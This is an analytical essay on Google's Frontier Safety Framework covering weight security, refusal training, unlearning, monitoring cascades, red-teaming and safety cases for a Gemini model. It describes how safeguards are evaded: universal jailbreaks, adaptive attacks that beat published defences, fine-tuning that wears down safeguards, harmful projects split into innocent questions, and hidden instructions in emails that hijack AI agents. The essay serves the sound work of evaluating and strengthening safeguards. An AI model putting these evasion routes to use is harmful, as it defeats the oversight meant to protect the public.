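Restricting researchers to narrow interfaces would slow their work and therefore innovation. But Google will have to accept much of that slowdown anyway if its models reach the AI research CCLs. They had apparently not done so by October 2026, when Google found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Because strong security takes a long time to build, Google would do better to begin before its models reach a threshold that requires it. It may be unreasonable to expect a private company to withstand a leading state's top-priority operation. Level 3 requires less than that, and it seems a better minimum than 2+ for models that cross the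 cyber CCL.

Google can also accept a lower security level than recommended if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similarly capable models elsewhere.

### The exception for open weights

Google also allows itself to skip the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and let people adapt it and run it on their own machines without sending data to its developer. But if the model has dangerous capabilities, open release gives everyone the weights that security is meant to protect from theft, and Google could not reverse the release.

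The exception replaces only the security requirement. Google must still judge that safeguards on the model's use have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That should be difficult for a dangerous model with open weights, because its users could bypass those safeguards as easily as someone who stole the weights. Google could most easily meet the condition by arguing that equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, so one more adds little risk.

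## Testing the safeguards and arguing that they are enough

When a dangerous model stays on the developer's servers, the case for releasing it depends on how well its safeguards hold. These safeguards are vetting, refusal training, capability suppression and monitoring.

### Refusal training

The simplest way to make a model refuse harmful requests is to give it a standing instruction, but further training works better. The developer shows the model refusals to imitate, or gives it pairs of answers and rewards it for preferring the harmless one. The training data must also include helpful answers to ordinary questions, because a model that refused everything would be useless.

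Shah and colleagues call the effect of this training "relatively shallow" compared with pre-training, the much longer stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. They cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning only puts a thin wrapper around abilities the model already has, and Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that most of the effect comes from changing the first few words of the model's response. On this account, the model still has the dangerous knowledge after the training.

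A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks, train the model to resist them, and repeat. Similar work on image classifiers has had discouraging results. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers in a decade on protecting classifiers from deceptive inputs, but someone with full access to one can still fool it easily. Google DeepMind's paper therefore expresses doubt that training alone can make a model fully robust.

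### Capability suppression

Suppression aims to leave a model unable to help with misuse even when it doesn't refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a high standard for complete removal: restoring the ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. A safeguard that met this standard would still work even if someone stole the weights.

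Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but classifying every document is expensive and error-prone. Unlearning instead edits a model after training, and researchers dispute whether it removes knowledge or only hides it. Deeb and Roger (2024), whom the paper cites, recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. Hiding knowledge still helps if attackers cannot get the weights, because it makes the knowledge harder to extract.

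Filtering has since looked more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

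### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful requests that the model's training fails to stop. A monitor can examine the user's request, the model's answer, the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier conversations. Examining a longer history helps the monitor recognise someone who has split a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions, but it also costs more and intrudes further on privacy.

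The detectors that need the least computing power are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works. Separate language models need more but can recognise subtler patterns, and human reviewers are the slowest. Developers can combine all three in a cascade. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day. A probe checks all of them and passes the most suspicious 1%, or 100,000, to a larger language model. If that model passes on 1% of those, human reviewers have 1,000 cases to read.

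A cascade saves money, but it can miss more harmful requests than either detector would alone. Suppose the probe and the larger model each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their errors are independent. The probe flags 90% of harmful requests for the larger model, which catches 90% of those, so the cascade catches 81% and misses 19%. Developers can reduce the share missed by making the probe oversensitive.

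The result is much better if both detectors check every request and either can block it. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both (10% of 10%). But 10% still get through if both detectors overlook the same requests, which is no better than using one. Shah and colleagues expect different techniques to fail in somewhat different ways, but note that research on combining them had not measured the benefit.

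The developer's response also matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. An attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts, so monitoring works better when false accounts are hard to open.

Closing accounts is hard on users whom the monitor flags by mistake. The developer can instead add an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model. Switching also lets the developer study what an attacker is trying to do, provided the weaker model is safe and the attacker doesn't change tactics after noticing the switch.

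### Red-teaming

An attacker can approach a dangerous ability by three routes: sending requests through the ordinary service, using a fine-tuning service to wear down the safeguards, or stealing the weights and avoiding the developer's services altogether. Shah and colleagues want testers to cover all three, in four steps:

1. State the safety case for the safeguards in detail.
2. Pick out an assumption on which it depends.
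3. Try to find cases where the assumption fails.
4. If it fails, decide whether the safety case still holds or the safeguards need repair.

For example, a developer might assume that its classifiers detect questions about one stage of making a biological weapon. If testers find a gap, the safety case may still hold, because an attacker would also need help with stages that the safeguards do cover. Testing a stated claim in this way gives results that are easier to interpret than those of a general search for bad answers.

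Ten testers working full time for a month put in about 1,600 hours, while 1,000 attackers who spend ten hours each put in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes giving testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. These should help close the gap, but nobody knows how many hours of an attacker's work they are worth.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also calls for testers who are independent of the people who built the safeguards. A designer who overlooked an attack when building a safeguard will probably overlook it again during testing. A separate internal team or an outside group is less likely to miss the same attack.

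### Test results in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best evidence that safeguards can work comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which tested classifiers that screen both requests and answers. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24% more computing power. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, four participants passed all eight levels within days, one with a universal jailbreak.

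The UK AI Security Institute reported similarly mixed results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That is a large improvement, though seven hours would not deter a skilled and committed group.

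Tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attackers do not adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes the same pattern in defences against a related attack, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page hijack a user's AI agent. Defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones.

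Google has also studied monitoring for cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes became less reliable when real traffic differed from their training examples. Better designs and more varied training data helped. Pairing probes with a language model gave high accuracy with little computation. Google used the findings in its public Gemini products.

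Google ran coverage tests and adversarial tests on the cyber and CBRN safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond across the range of requests they should catch. Adversarial tests measure how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and how severe those jailbreaks are. A jailbreak that yields a vague summary is much less dangerous than one that yields working instructions. Google then released the model generally, which its framework permits only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

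### The safeguard safety case

The argument for releasing a model like Argon could run as follows:

1. The developer has identified every important route to the dangerous ability.
2. Testers attacked the safeguards on each route at least as effectively as real attackers would.
3. The testers found no practical way to get enough help to cause severe harm.
4. The safeguards will work as well after release as they did in the tests.
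5. If reaching the ability is that difficult, the remaining risk is tolerable.
6. So the developer can release the model.

The first premise depends on the developer's imagination, and independent testers can help with that. The second is hard to establish because the developer has to guess how much skill and time attackers will put in.

Even if the third is true, it doesn't show that the safeguards have no serious flaw. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts and all fail. That result would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 0.1%. At that rate, attackers who made 100,000 attempts could expect about 100 successes. Real attempts are not independent, which makes matters worse because once one person finds a method that works, others can copy it.

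The fourth premise can fail when someone invents a new attack or the developer changes the product. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend periodic retesting.

The fifth premise is the least developed, because the authors have no method for turning red-team results into a level of risk. A simple formula shows what is missing:

*expected attacks = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share who then carry out an attack because of the model's help*

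If 200 people try to misuse a model in a year, 1% get past the safeguards and 5% of those carry out an attack, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. If 2,000 people try, it is one a year, even though the safeguards are equally good. Red-teaming helps to estimate only the share of people who get past the safeguards. The developer also has to estimate how much damage each attack would do, and someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

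Safety cases are still useful because a written case shows which estimates the decision depends on, and a reviewer can reject it if those estimates are implausible. But the authors expect early cases to rest largely on expert judgement, and a developer should not present such a judgement as a measurement.

### Google's review before release

Google changed its review considerably between versions 2.0 and 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework:

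| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that need review | General availability | External deployments, including limited ones |
| What the reviewers decide | Whether the safety case for each CCL is adequate | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case as part of the evidence at a CCL |
| Comparison with other companies' models | Can lower the recommended security | Can lower the recommended security and count in favour of release |
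| Who decides | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" |

The wider scope is an improvement, because under version 2.0 Google could have given a model to thousands of selected customers before this review. Version 3.1 also covers models that reach the lower CBRN threshold, although these do not need a safety case.

Google should also require a safety case when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, as was reportedly the case with Argon, and not only when a model "has reached" one. Otherwise, Google would not have to write a safety case when its tests are inconclusive.

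The most contentious change concerns other companies' models. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) could recommend less security if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. In version 3.1, Google also considers other companies' models when it judges its deployment safeguards. If a public model is just as capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Version 3.1 drops the condition that the other models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

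A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on Gemini would inconvenience honest users without stopping many attackers. Google treats the comparison as one factor among several, so a rival model's weak safeguards do not automatically justify a release.

But the allowance could lower standards across the industry. If one company releases a poorly protected model, a second can cite it to justify weaker safeguards, and the first can then cite the second. A judgement that two models are "similarly capable" could also be wrong, since models with similar test scores may help with different parts of an attack. And the rival might later improve its safeguards or withdraw its model, leaving Google's as the easier one to misuse. The allowance also undercuts Google's choice to measure danger against a world without generative AI, because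 a rival's model can make a release look more acceptable without changing that measurement. If Google keeps the allowance, it should name the rival model in the safety case and reconsider its decision when that model changes.

Google also reviews its own safety case. Its staff know the system best, can respond quickly to new attacks, and can examine weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. But the company profits from a release, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its reviewers were strict. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, but version 3.1 names none.

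Publication is a partial remedy. In 2025 Fortune reported criticism of the short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a Google spokesperson promised a fuller safety report once per model family. The Argon report, at more than 90 pages, is clearly better than that card. It has a section on independent outside testing for each of the three misuse abilities, but none in the chapter on safeguards. Outside reviewers with confidential access could check the safeguards too, and publish their verdict without the details of successful attacks.

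### What other developers do

Attackers can switch to a less protected model, so Google says its measures will be effective at reducing the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Google is open about this limit, but it gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

The plan also works only if a few developers control all the models with dangerous abilities. Companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published the weights of strong models. Once a model with published weights has a dangerous ability, safeguards on other companies' models stop only the people who cannot find or run that model.

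Blocking access is still useful before that point. If published models acquire an ability nine months after Gemini does, Google's safeguards could give society nine months to prepare, though the benefit depends on how people use that time.

### Societal readiness

Shah and colleagues propose using AI to strengthen society's defences during that time. Unlike blocking access, this readiness does not require anyone to identify the bad user or control the model. A hospital that has repaired a flaw is protected against attacks on it whether the attacker uses Gemini, a stolen copy or a published model. But a developer cannot do this alone, because the hospital has to install the repair.

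For cyberattacks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests working with power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to patch weaknesses, and building detection systems that raise fewer false alarms. For biological threats, it suggests looking for early signs of an outbreak in public data, or for genetic fragments in wastewater that are increasing roughly exponentially. If infections double every three days, a warning 12 days earlier arrives when there are only one-sixteenth as many. To stop the outbreak, health services still need tests, treatments and the capacity to respond.

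The paper suggests countering deception with tools such as SynthID, Google's system for putting an invisible mark in AI-generated content and detecting it. Google said in November 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 20 billion items. The mark helps to identify content from generators that use it, but its absence doesn't show that a person made the content. SynthID also does nothing about true or human-written material used to manipulate people.

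Google's clearest results are in software. In July 2025 the company said its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before attackers who knew of it could exploit it. In October 2025 it reported that CodeMender, the repair agent it later offered to Fairwind members, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. A year later, Kovacs reported Google's statement that Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. These are real gains, but the number of repairs does not measure how many serious flaws remain or how many organisations have installed the fixes.

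Google already relies on such defences to justify recommending only level 2+ security at the cyber and manipulation CCLs. But it requires only security and deployment mitigations, so a model can pass review without evidence that society's defences are ready. Google could address this by naming the defences it relies on and confirming they are in place before a general release, for instance by checking how many Fairwind members have installed the critical fixes.
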